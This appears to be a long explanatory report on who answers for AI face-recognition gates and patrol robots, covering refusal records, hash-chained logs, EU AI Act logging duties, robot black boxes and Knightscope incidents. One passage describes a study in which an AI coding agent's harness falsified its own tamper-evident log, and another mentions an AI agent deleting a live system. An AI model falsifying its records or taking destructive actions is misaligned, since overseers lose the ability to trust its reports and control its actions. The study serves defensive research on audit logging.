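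### One refusal, recorded in full

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests in a non-binding guide that records include the software's version and settings, the source of the input and the result. Its example for workplace face recognition adds the picture of the face, the confidence level, the camera and any changes to the system. The fictional record below also covers the history of the threshold and what the reviewer saw. It includes a digest, a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the code.

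| Field | Ruth's record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Picture from the north door and its digest | Whether the picture was usable |
| Software | Version 5.2, unchanged since June | Whether a vendor's update caused the problem |
| Score | 90 | How close she came to a match |
| Threshold | 92, raised from 89 on Friday at 21:40 from the integrator's account | Who made the door stricter |
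| List entry | Current employee, photographed by the personnel department in 2024 | Whether the operator enrolled her properly |
| Rule | Below the threshold, ask the control room | Who chose what happens after a low score |
| Connection | Online, list updated at 06:45 | Whether the door used old information |
| Action | 06:58:12, door stayed shut and control room called | What the machine did by itself |
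| What the reviewer saw | The new picture only, because the stored one did not load | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |
| What the reviewer did | 06:59:40, pressed "refuse" | Whether a person confirmed the refusal |

This record rules out most of the possible causes. The software had not changed, and Ruth's earlier records show that she usually scored 90 or 91, so the vendor's model scored her as it normally did. Her list entry was valid and the reader was online. Her score would have opened the door under the old threshold of 89, so Friday night's change to the threshold caused the refusal. The integrator is accountable for that change unless it can show that the operator asked for it.

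The screen did not show Ruth's stored photograph, so the reviewer had nothing to compare her face with and should have reported the missing picture instead of pressing "refuse". The operator is accountable for a screen that let a reviewer turn away an employee without seeing her photograph.

Some doubt remains even with all ten fields. Several technicians may share the integrator's account, or one of the operator's managers may have asked for the change by telephone.

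When a decision relies on a watchlist, the most important thing to record is often who supplied the entry. Facewatch was able to suspend the user who had falsely reported Byron Long, presumably because its records linked the report to that user. Even a complete record of the face comparison would have shown only that the system recognised Long correctly, and would not have identified the user who reported him.

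Logs can easily leave out what the people handling an alert knew. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that logs typically cover inputs, outputs and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. At Kenwood High School, a log of Omnilert's alerts could show that reviewers had cancelled the gun alert, but not why the principal did not know it had been cancelled. Investigators would also need a record of what appeared on her screen and when.

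### Checking what an operator promises

Good records also let outsiders check an operator's public statements. Sainsbury's, for example, tells customers that trained colleagues review every alert before anyone acts on it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim until someone specifies the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how to reach a verdict.

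A checkable version of the claim might be that, in January 2026, a trained employee compared both pictures before staff at one named shop approached anyone because of an alert. One approach without a comparison would disprove it. Confirming it is harder, because an auditor would need evidence of every approach, including any that staff never wrote down. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao recommends a verdict of "undecidable" that names the missing record. Even a complete record would show only that an employee pressed a button, not that they understood what they were confirming.

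### How to notice that someone has changed the record

Ruth's record combines times from the reader, the control room and the server that stores the threshold. If the control room's clock ran two minutes slow, the reviewer would appear to have refused her before she arrived, so the devices need to synchronise their clocks regularly. When a reader reconnects after being offline, it should also record how far its clock had drifted.

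A system can make later changes visible by linking its entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a digest calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's digest. A toy version multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the integrator wants to change Ruth's score from 90 to 80, so that the old threshold would also have kept her out.

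| Entry | Original score | Original digest | Digest after changing Ruth's score to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A colleague | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2. Ruth | 90 | 7 × 95 + 90 = 755, so 55 | 7 × 95 + 80 = 745, so 45 |
| 3. Another colleague | 97 | 7 × 55 + 97 = 482, so 82 | 7 × 45 + 97 = 412, so 12 |

If the integrator changes only the score, the digest of 55 no longer matches the entry. Replacing the digest with 45 makes the third entry wrong. Real systems compute the digest from the whole entry with a function such as SHA-256, whose digests are so long that nobody should be able to find a different entry with the same one. The toy version has only 100 possible digests, so finding such an entry would be easy.

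But someone who controls the log can recalculate every later digest too. The altered chain, ending in 12, is as consistent as the original, so only someone who had kept the original final digest, 82, somewhere else could detect the forgery. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes (2026)* makes the same point about audit logs for AI agents. A log kept in the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

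An operator can solve this by sending its latest digest every hour to its insurer or a timestamping service. The digest is only a short code, so the operator does not have to share anyone's face data. The outside copy also helps detect whether someone has deleted the end of the log. *PerceptFence (2026)*, which describes a program that filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen, reports that the program's chain check accepts a log that is empty or missing its last entries. In the toy example, the first two entries would still fit together if someone deleted the third.

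### What a hash chain cannot prove

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a faulty reader had originally recorded Ruth's score as 80, the chain would have protected the false number just as well as the true one.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose a false log. They made the program that runs an AI coding agent falsify its own hash-chained log. In 14 runs the program left out one of the AI model's replies, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a separate log of the messages between the program and the model, which the program could not edit, exposed every falsification.

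Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second log. The researchers altered 115 records, each in one place, and asked 20 people to find the altered copies. Three people read each record, and by majority vote they caught 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched records. These were logs of computer work, so the percentages may not apply to doors, but a false door record can look just as orderly as a true one.

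Entrances often already have a second source that could be used to check the access log. A switch on the door frame registers whether the door opened, and a turnstile can count the people who pass. If the turnstile counts 412 people and the access log has 409 admissions, three may have entered without leaving a record, though the count does not identify them. The two numbers also need to be recorded by separate software, so that a fault in one program does not affect both.

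A hash chain cannot reveal what nobody recorded. In one period, Rite Aid's employees failed to record what happened after about two thirds of alerts, and chaining the entries they did make would not have supplied the missing ones. *Agent Flight Recorder (2026)*, which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### What the AI Act requires

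Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as a ceiling camera used to spot banned customers, *artificialintelligenceact.eu's Article 12* also lists the minimum that must be recorded. The table compares that minimum with what someone might ask after a wrongful stop.

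| Question | Does the minimum record answer it? |
|---|---|
| When was the system in use? | Yes |
| Which watchlist did it search? | Yes |
| Which picture led to the match? | Yes |
| Who verified the match? | Yes |
| What were the score and the threshold? | Not necessarily |
| Which version of the software was running? | Not necessarily |
| What did the reviewers see? | Not necessarily |
| Whom did the system fail to recognise? | No |

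A vendor could meet this minimum and still leave an investigator unable to tell whether an error came from a bad algorithm or a badly chosen threshold. Article 12's general duty may require more, since it is hard to monitor a system without knowing its version or settings, but the law does not list either as a field to record.

More detailed standards were still unfinished in September 2026. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. The German engineering association VDE says the European standard is intended to be harmonised under the AI Act, which would give vendors an officially recognised way to comply.

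Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require the provider (usually the vendor) and the operator to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Where relevant, the vendor's instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. These duties appear in *Osborne Clarke's Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026)*, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The July amendments postponed the duties without changing their content.

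These recording requirements probably would not apply to Ruth's door, because the Commission's draft guidelines do not treat a reader that employees deliberately face as high-risk. The AESIA guide, which predates the draft, applies the minimum recording requirements for remote identification to its workplace example, including the names of the two people who verified the result. An employer could sensibly record most of this information anyway, because it will need those records when an employee complains.

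### Deleting faces without losing the evidence

Deleting faces at once protects passers-by. Foodstuffs deletes any picture that scores below 93% within 60 seconds, so it keeps almost no record of a shopper who matches nobody. But if a violent offender on the list scores 92%, that picture is deleted too, and the supermarket cannot find out how many such people it missed.

Keeping every face for six months would be hard to justify for that information. The imaginary shop with 10,000 visitors a day would store about 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of people who had done nothing wrong. It could instead keep every alert, which at 6.8 a day would come to only about 1,240 records.

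Short retention can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Security footage cleared Long of theft, but B&M had been due to delete it in three days. AESIA says organisations may not destroy records involved in legal proceedings without authorisation, but a lawsuit may start months after the footage has been deleted. An operator can avoid this by preserving the relevant records as soon as someone complains.

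Some designs store a digest in place of personal data. *Mandato (2026)*, a proposed system for controlling AI agents, does this so that someone can disclose the original data later without the log holding all of it. This works only if somebody still has the original. If a shop deletes the camera's picture of a customer and keeps only the digest, nobody can recover the face from it, and the digest can only confirm that a picture someone produces is the same one.

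A shop can estimate how many listed people its system misses by using a test list of staff, as the College of Policing advises police forces to do. It can also count the scores just below the threshold without saving the faces. A sudden rise in that count might mean that a camera has moved or a light has failed. Neither method could prove that the system missed a particular offender on a given day, but that is probably a reasonable limitation to accept to avoid storing everyone's face.

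### Black boxes for robots

A robot makes many more decisions than a door, and some depend on how its software had interpreted its surroundings a moment earlier. Aviation has long handled this kind of problem with flight data recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that larger aircraft began to carry them in 1958 and that modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed a similar recorder for robots in 2017. They called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be irresponsible to use social robots (robots that interact with people) without one.

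The 2022 draft standard has useful features for a robot at a gate. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. The recorder records both its own time and the robot's, in case the two clocks differ, and it must store the name and contact details of a responsible person.

The draft has other weaknesses for settling disputes. It makes recording the robot's decisions and reasons optional. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so a robot that stays on patrol after an incident may erase the evidence. The draft's checksum can detect accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes to the data.

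Investigators need witness accounts as well as data from a recorder. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes volunteers acting out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers then investigated it by combining interviews with data from the black box.

TRACE, a newer design described in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026), is meant to record why a robot acted. It divides each decision into four layers, and each adds to the record. The robot identifies objects from its sensors, estimates what is going on, chooses an action and checks whether it carried that action out. In one example, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and logged that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. From a similar record at a gate, a visitor could learn what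 would have changed the result.

| TRACE's measure | What it counts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Share of the factors in a decision that someone can follow back to a sensor reading | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | Share of the time covered by records | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | Share of decisions with the action, the alternatives and the reason all in the log | 98.1% |

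These results come from 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse, 100 in each of five situations. Temel chose how often parts of the simulated recorder would fail, so the results largely reflect those choices. For example, Temel set the program to cut off the robot's reason in 2% of decisions and, in another 2.5%, to run out of time to work out what would have changed the robot's choice. Together, these settings should spoil about 22 of the 500 records.

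The paper reports 23 incomplete records, but 23 out of 500 leaves 95.4% complete, not 98.1%. Temel did not run the rival methods, so their published scores are estimates. No investigator tried to use the logs.

The third measure also checks only whether the log contains a reason, so a robot that always logged a false reason could score 100%. TRACE shows what a robot's record might contain, but the experiment does not show that such a record would help settle a real dispute.

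Even an accurately recorded reason can mislead if the robot was wrong about its surroundings. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves at 1.2 metres a second and needs 0.95 metres to stop. If its view is blocked and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear space, it should not proceed. But an old map may show the path as free, and the log will then show a normal-looking decision made with high confidence. To discover the mistake, an investigator needs to know how old the map was and how much clear space the sensors had confirmed. Barak Or, who runs the company STATE16, proposes recording this evidence together with the proposed action, the limits that applied, the decision and any fallback.

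Storage is manageable for a single site. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of full records a day. Six months of records would take roughly 300 to 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

For large fleets, the paper suggests keeping full records of every decision for 24 hours, and after that only of decisions the system has flagged. But a robot is unlikely to flag a stranger it wrongly let past, and the operator may not discover the intruder until a week later, when the full record would be gone.

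### Who holds the log, and who can see it?

The records of one refusal may be split up, with the scores on the vendor's server, the settings history at the integrator and the incident notes at the guard contractor. Who can read, copy and delete these records matters more here than who legally owns them. The AI Act's duty to keep logs likewise depends on who controls them. An operator that can see only a summary on a screen may have to request the evidence from the company it suspects.

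Ruth can request her personal data, which should include her picture and probably her score. Her employer may argue that the history of the threshold isn't her personal data, because it describes the door. She might then receive an accurate copy of her record and still not learn that the integrator had changed the threshold. For high-risk systems, Article 21 lets a competent authority require the provider to hand over the logs it controls, but it does not give that power to the excluded person.

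An operator could give everyone it refuses a receipt with a case number, the time and the latest digest from the log. Ruth would then hold a copy of the digest outside the operator's control. If somebody later rewrote her entry, the new chain would no longer match the digest on her receipt. The digest would not tell her why the door stayed shut.

Sometimes the necessary record will not exist. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty then but leaves the question open. The excluded person had no say in what the system recorded, so it seems fairer for a gap in the record to count against the party that could have filled it. For example, the New Zealand supermarkets wrote the 104 unclear notes, and customers could not have made them clearer.

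## Who answers when a patrol robot challenges, blocks or ignores someone?

A patrol robot steers itself around a site, but people elsewhere usually make the decisions that matter most to a visitor. The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs around 180 kilograms. According to *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019), it patrols a set area by itself and sends what it records to human analysts, who decide what to do. Some robots also check number plates against a database. A chief executive quoted in Suffolk University's *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards* puts the rate at up to 300 a minute.

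Onboard software controls when the robot turns and stops, so the vendor is the main party to question after a collision. If an alert goes unanswered, the control-room staff's employer has to explain why. Spoken orders can come from the software or the control room, because a robot can play a preset message or relay the voice of someone watching through its cameras.

### Most of the known deployments have ended

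Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, searched news articles and contacted contract holders to track security robots in the United States. It found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The count probably misses robots that patrol private warehouses without publicity. A contract can also end for reasons other than failure. Salem, Oregon, for example, stopped using three robots in a parking garage because it ran out of money for them.

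San Antonio's airport tried a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024. The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and it did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. A one-year lease would have cost $21,000, about half an American guard's annual pay, but the airport turned it down. If a robot cannot handle door alarms, the airport still has to pay a person to do it.

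In Tempe, Arizona, a robot from the company Daxbot told an onlooker to "leave the premises" of a mixed-use campus. The onlooker outwitted it, and a video of the encounter went viral. Adam Pioth, who posted the video and often visited the robots, told Proof News that the robots later stopped shouting that he was trespassing. Instead, they would pause, face him and then roll slowly on.

### The toddler at the shopping centre

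In July 2016, a K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng, collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. Farber (2016), in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, reports that the boy's right foot swelled but did not break.

Knightscope apologised for what it called a "freakish accident" but disputed the mother's account. According to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016), the company said that the robot had veered left to avoid the boy, that he then ran backwards into it, and that the robot stopped and he fell.

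The company based this on the robot's own video and sensor data. One of its executives told KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* that the robot had recorded no motor fault or vibration, as it would have if it had run over someone. But The Stanford Daily reports that Knightscope accepted that the sensors had not registered an obstacle correctly. If so, the lack of a recorded fault or vibration is poor evidence, because it could mean either that the wheels touched nothing or that a heavy machine did not register a toddler's foot. An independent investigator could have tested this by driving the robot over a dummy foot and checking whether it recorded a fault.

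Knightscope had the best chance to prevent the accident because it chose the sensors and decided how the robot should react to a child. Veering works well for avoiding a pillar, but a toddler may run the same way, so stopping earlier might have been safer.

The shopping centre chose to run the robot where families shop, but could have kept it to the car park or to the hours after closing. The centre may also have had a warning. Teng said a guard told her that a robot had hurt another child earlier that week, but Knightscope said this was its first reported injury. Both could be true if the guard knew of the earlier accident and nobody told Knightscope. In that case, the centre or the company that employed its guards would deserve much of the blame for leaving the robot on patrol.

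Knightscope noted in its report that the boy had run away from his guardians. Toddlers do this in shopping centres every day, so the vendor and the operator should have planned for it.

The company also said that its robots had driven over 25,000 miles in 35,000 hours without any report of a similar accident. Even with no accidents in 35,000 hours, the 3/*n* rule of thumb shows only that such accidents probably happen less than once in about 11,700 hours, or about 16 months of one robot patrolling day and night. The record also treats an hour in an empty car park the same as an hour among small children.

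### The emergency button in Huntington Park

In June 2019, police in Huntington Park, California, put a K5 patrol robot in the city's largest park. They called it HP RoboCop, and its body was marked "POLICE". When a fight broke out nearby, Cogo Guebara pressed its emergency button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, sometimes telling people to keep the park clean, according to Gizmodo, citing NBC News. Another witness called the police. About 15 minutes later, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding cut on her head.

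The button called Knightscope instead of the police, who also could not open the robot's live video, Gizmodo Australia reports. It is unclear whether anyone at Knightscope answered. "It just kept ringing and ringing," Guebara said, in an account quoted by IFLScience.

The police had promised the city council much more. In their report asking for approval, described in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, they said the robot could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal" and alert them to faces, number plates and smartphones on a "blacklist". The documents the city released did not explain how anyone would get onto that list. Brown (2019), in *Knightscope Contracts/Communications*, asked the city for training material on the use of the robot's data, including the legal standard for using the technology. The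 city replied that no such document existed.

The police department could have found the problem by pressing the button once before the robot went on patrol. It could then have covered the button, or added a sign telling visitors to use their phones, until the button was connected to the police. Knightscope presumably knew where the calls went and should have made sure its customer did too. The word "POLICE" made the mistake more dangerous because it gave Guebara a good reason to keep pressing the button instead of dialling 911. A working button might not have prevented the injury, since the fight had already begun, but help might have come sooner.

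The city was paying $8,000 a month, and one invoice included a prorated credit of $1,066 for four days when the robot was out of service. The robot was running during the fight, so such a credit would presumably not have applied.

The button reached police dispatchers by February 2020, according to Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). The company also published a police analysis comparing June to December 2019 with the same months of 2018, before the robot arrived.

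| Police records at the park | 2018, without the robot | 2019, with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 277 | 249 |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 |
| Citations | 120 | 38 |

The police concluded that the robot was having a positive impact. That may be true, but the analysis did not compare the park with a similar one that had no robot. Citations could also have fallen because officers visited less often. While the button was calling Knightscope, the police figures would have missed anyone who pressed it and gave up. The city renewed the contract for a sixth year in 2024, according to Knightscope.

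### What is a robot's order worth?

On private land, the owner or tenant can generally decide who may stay, within the limits of discrimination law. A guard who asks someone to leave is passing on that decision, and a robot can do the same, much as a sign or recorded announcement can. A visitor who hears the message and stays may become a trespasser, but only because the owner or tenant has withdrawn permission, since the robot has no authority of its own.

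The robot's order therefore has only as much force as the owner's right to give it. If the robot mistakes a tenant for an intruder, the lease still applies. The order has no force on a public pavement outside the site. A city that puts a robot in a park still has to follow its own rules about who may use the park and when.

It may also be hard to prove that the person received the order. A robot's log can show that the loudspeaker played a warning, but a deaf visitor may not have heard it and a tourist may not have understood it.

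A guard's licence applies to a person and does not pass to a robot. California security firms must confirm that an employee has a valid registration before letting them work as a guard, according to CalMatters' *SB 652* (2025). The California Bureau of Security and Investigative Services' *New Legislation Alert* explains that applicants must also complete training in the power to arrest and the appropriate use of force. CalMatters' *SB 1148* (2026) describes a further requirement of at least 32 hours of training in the six months after registration. A shop that replaces a guard with a robot loses someone with this training without gaining any new power over its customers.

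Blocking someone is more serious than speaking to them. A robot that stands in a doorway to keep a stranger out does roughly what a locked door does. But if it traps someone in a corridor, the operator could face a claim for false imprisonment, just as it could if a guard had trapped them. The claim would normally fail if the person had another reasonable way out. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit is dangerous regardless of trespass law.

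When a robot uses force, it matters who made the decision. *Policing Police Robots*, by the law professor Elizabeth Joh, discusses the robot that police in Dallas used in 2016 to kill a man with a pound of explosive. The police controlled that robot remotely, so a person had decided to kill him. Joh expects many police robots to use AI soon. In Calo, Chizeck and colleagues' *Accountability for the Actions of Robots*, a panel discussion that included Joh, Howard Chizeck starts with factory robots, which run a program while people stay behind yellow lines. A patrol robot works among people with no such line to separate them from it. If it used force automatically, the decision would have been made months earlier by whoever wrote the rule it followed, and the operator would have to answer for adopting that rule.

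American lawmakers have paid more attention to force than to mistaken orders. A New York bill would have banned civilians from arming robots or using them to physically restrain people, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. California's legislature unanimously passed a robot bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it as too restrictive for the police. In July, the law firm Mintz (2026) considered a Massachusetts bill the most advanced in the country, though it had not yet become law.

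### Do people do what a robot guard says?

Many people obey a robot's order even when nothing enforces it. In one field experiment, researchers put a robot in front of an exit on Sunday afternoons. It announced that the exit was closed and directed people to another one 30 metres away, but they could still walk around the robot and press a button to open the door. When the robot spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. When it had no sign but opened its arms and rose to its full height as people approached, 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment gives operators no reason to make a robot more threatening.

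The detour was short, and people might resist more if a robot kept them from their jobs. But if most people walk away, an operator may hear very little about its robot's mistakes, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that the robot challenges the right people.

To study what people think of robot guards, Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robot that checks badges at a secure entrance. The robot admits two men but refuses a third, who looks confused and steps closer to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning and then flashes a powerful strobe light at him. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did.

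Two similar studies measured viewers' trust in security robots. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), the robot's reliability affected how much the 320 participants trusted it. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), 340 participants trusted a robot more if it was described as having benevolent rather than self-protective aims. In both studies, people were more willing to have such robots at military sites than in public places.

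None of these viewers had a light flashed in their own eyes. The results also show how an operator could gain trust with a friendly description without making its robot more accurate. The confused man needed a person to look at his badge, but the robot treated a second attempt to scan it as a threat.

Another survey, reported in *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, asked Europeans how much various uses of healthcare robots threatened values such as safety, fairness and accountability. Refusing entry, for example to someone with a fever or without a mask, was among the uses that worried them most, but the median rating of the threat to accountability was only 3 out of 5.

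### When the robot wants to come in

People can also be too willing to let in a robot that has no right to enter. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot outside locked student residences at Harvard. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which asked passers-by to let it in. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for an invented company. In others it started inside and asked to be let out.

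| The robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| To go out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To come in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To come in with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, but people still helped it in 13 of them. One group asked the robot whether it had a card for the door. It only repeated its request, and the group let it in.

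These samples were small and mostly students, and people hold doors for human strangers too. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 US government test in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The main difference with a robot is that nobody can tell who controls it, and it may carry a camera for someone a mile away.

Signs at the Harvard doors told residents not to let others in behind them, so the university could have blamed any resident who admitted a robot. But when 16 of 21 people make the same mistake, the operator should expect it and change how the entrance works. It could give authorised robots their own electronic passes and tell residents that any robot without one must wait for a guard.

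### One company for the robots and the guards

In 2026 Knightscope bought Event Risk, an American guard company, so it could sell robots and guards together. William Santana Li, who runs Knightscope, told Proof News that technology "cannot do everything — and neither can people".

The purchase could simplify accountability. In Huntington Park, the police and the vendor each controlled part of what happened after someone pressed the button. If one company supplied the robot, watched its video and employed the guard who responded, it could not blame another contractor for a lost call. It would also have to hire guards with the licences and training that its robots lack.

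But the same company would then investigate its own mistakes. If a robot failed to report an intruder, the company might prefer to blame a guard for missing the alert, because a guard's error would hurt sales less than a fault in every K5. To find out what happened, an operator needs direct access to the robot's records. The operator also remains answerable to its visitors for the rules it has chosen, as BNSF was for its gates. Knightscope has lost money since it was founded in 2013, so an operator that expects it to pay for accidents should check the company's insurance.

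### Safety rules and the first lawsuits

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines that move around by themselves, including patrol robots. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, animals and obstacles that its movement could endanger. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to receive information from it and stop it remotely. These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer.

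Detection alone might not have prevented the accident in Palo Alto, since by Knightscope's account the robot detected the boy and tried to avoid him. The manufacturer also has to consider what happens if a person moves unexpectedly. The regulation covers machine safety, so it does not help a tenant whom a safe robot orders to leave.

The closest lawsuits so far involve delivery robots. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who says a robot repeatedly struck and injured her. Separately, a New Jersey man said he planned to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, alleging that a robot hit him while he was cycling. If these cases reach judgment, they may show how courts divide responsibility between the company that runs a robot service and the company that supplies the machine. A shopping centre and its robot vendor could face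 the same question after a collision. Pioth, whom the robots only accused of trespassing, would have no injury to sue over.

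## How can responsibility be divided before anything goes wrong?

The parties involved in an AI-enabled gate can agree, before it goes into use, who will explain an error, repair it and pay for it. The most basic objection is that nobody controls a machine that learns, so nobody can fairly be held accountable for it.

### Can anyone answer for a machine that learns?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it, and that control requires knowing how it will behave. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator that knowledge. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But if a machine keeps learning after the sale, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

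Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns by trial and error to reduce waiting times in an office tower. It leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer did not choose this behaviour, and such a machine cannot learn without making mistakes. Matthias thinks people will not give up such machines, so society has to face cases where nobody is responsible.

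Unlike the lift, a typical face recognition gate does not learn while in use. The vendor trains the algorithm beforehand, and it stays the same until someone installs an update. People also choose the threshold, the list and what happens after a match. Even if a gate adjusted its own threshold to shorten queues, somebody would have decided to allow that and could have set limits.

The objection is stronger for a single mistake than for the total number of mistakes. Nobody can foresee that the software will confuse a particular customer with a particular thief, but the manager of the imaginary supermarket could work out that there would be about five false alerts a day. Matthias rejects this kind of reply because a statistic about how well lifts usually work is no guarantee against an error. That is a good reason not to call the manager careless over one false match, but it does not excuse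 the manager from preparing for the five customers or answering to them afterwards.

### Too many people to blame

Responsibility can be hard to assign even without machine learning. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, describes the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard to say who is responsible. Gates have this problem too, and it is harder there because the people work for several companies.

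Thompson, a political theorist, thinks organisations get away with too many excuses. If "someone else would have done it" excused one employee, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible. Executives also cannot plead ignorance of a particular mistake if they should have known that such mistakes were likely. For example, a manager who pays guards a bonus for every person they stop should expect wrongful stops.

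Even so, the harm an organisation does can be much greater than any one person's fault. Thompson therefore recommends appointing overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame. The overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, but it is difficult to find people who are both. A hospital's head of security knows its gates well but may have chosen them, while an outsider may never have seen the control room.

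### What gap remains?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the lack of anyone who deserves blame. The other three arise when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other because they relied on software they do not understand, when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, and when the people who design or use a system do not notice or care that they have a duty to prevent harm.

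Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility gaps matter and that closing them is possible. Some philosophers compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not settle this alone.

One proposal is that for every relevant action of a system, at least one person should understand the system's abilities and limits, know that they may have to answer for the action, and be capable of doing their part. This would help to prevent moral crumple zones, in which people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A security manager who receives the false alert figures and can raise the alert threshold meets the condition, but a guard who sees only a blurred picture does not.

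In a 2026 column republished by AIhub, Medsker and Virmani argue that a machine's "decision" always comes from goals, limits and options that people originally chose. If an AI agent deletes a company's live computer system, people gave it permission to delete things, designed its training and authorised its use. The same is true of a gate that refuses a visitor.

But even when a decision can be traced to a person, that person may never have thought about it. *The decision no one authored*, an essay on AI and responsibility, calls this an "answerability gap". Suppose an integrator leaves the threshold at the vendor's default of 90, and a hospital manager signs a 60-page form that mentions it on page 41. The signature shows that the manager approved the threshold, but nobody considered whether 90 was right for a hospital. The hospital can close this gap by having someone choose the number and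 write down why.

Dividing responsibility in advance cannot eliminate every case in which nobody is to blame. If everyone has taken reasonable care and a rare false match still happens, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but somebody can still apologise, correct the record and pay compensation.

### Four ways to assign a duty

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of lawyers advising the European Commission, considered who should bear the cost when digital technology causes harm. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), mentions, among others, whoever controls the risk, whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, whoever benefits, and whoever can insure against it most cheaply.

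These principles often lead to different answers. Suppose a small vendor releases an update that gives a hospital many more false alerts.

| Principle | Who should bear the cost? |
|---|---|
| Control of the cause | The vendor, which wrote and released the update |
| Cheapest prevention | The hospital or the vendor, depending on how many customers the vendor has |
| Profit | Both, since the vendor earns a fee and the hospital saves on guards |
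| Ability to pay | The hospital, if the vendor has little money and no insurance |

The number of customers affects whether the vendor or the hospitals can test an update more cheaply, because the vendor needs to test it only once. If a proper test costs the vendor £50,000 but each hospital can run a good enough test for £1,000, ten hospitals can do the work for £10,000. With 200 hospitals, the total would be £200,000, so it would be cheaper for the vendor to test it.

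Profit is harder to measure than control, especially if a hospital's main benefit from a system is that fewer patients hit its nurses. The Expert Group therefore gives priority to control when one company decides to use a system and another continuously runs or updates it. If the technology is dangerous enough, the party with more control over the risk would be liable even if it was not at fault.

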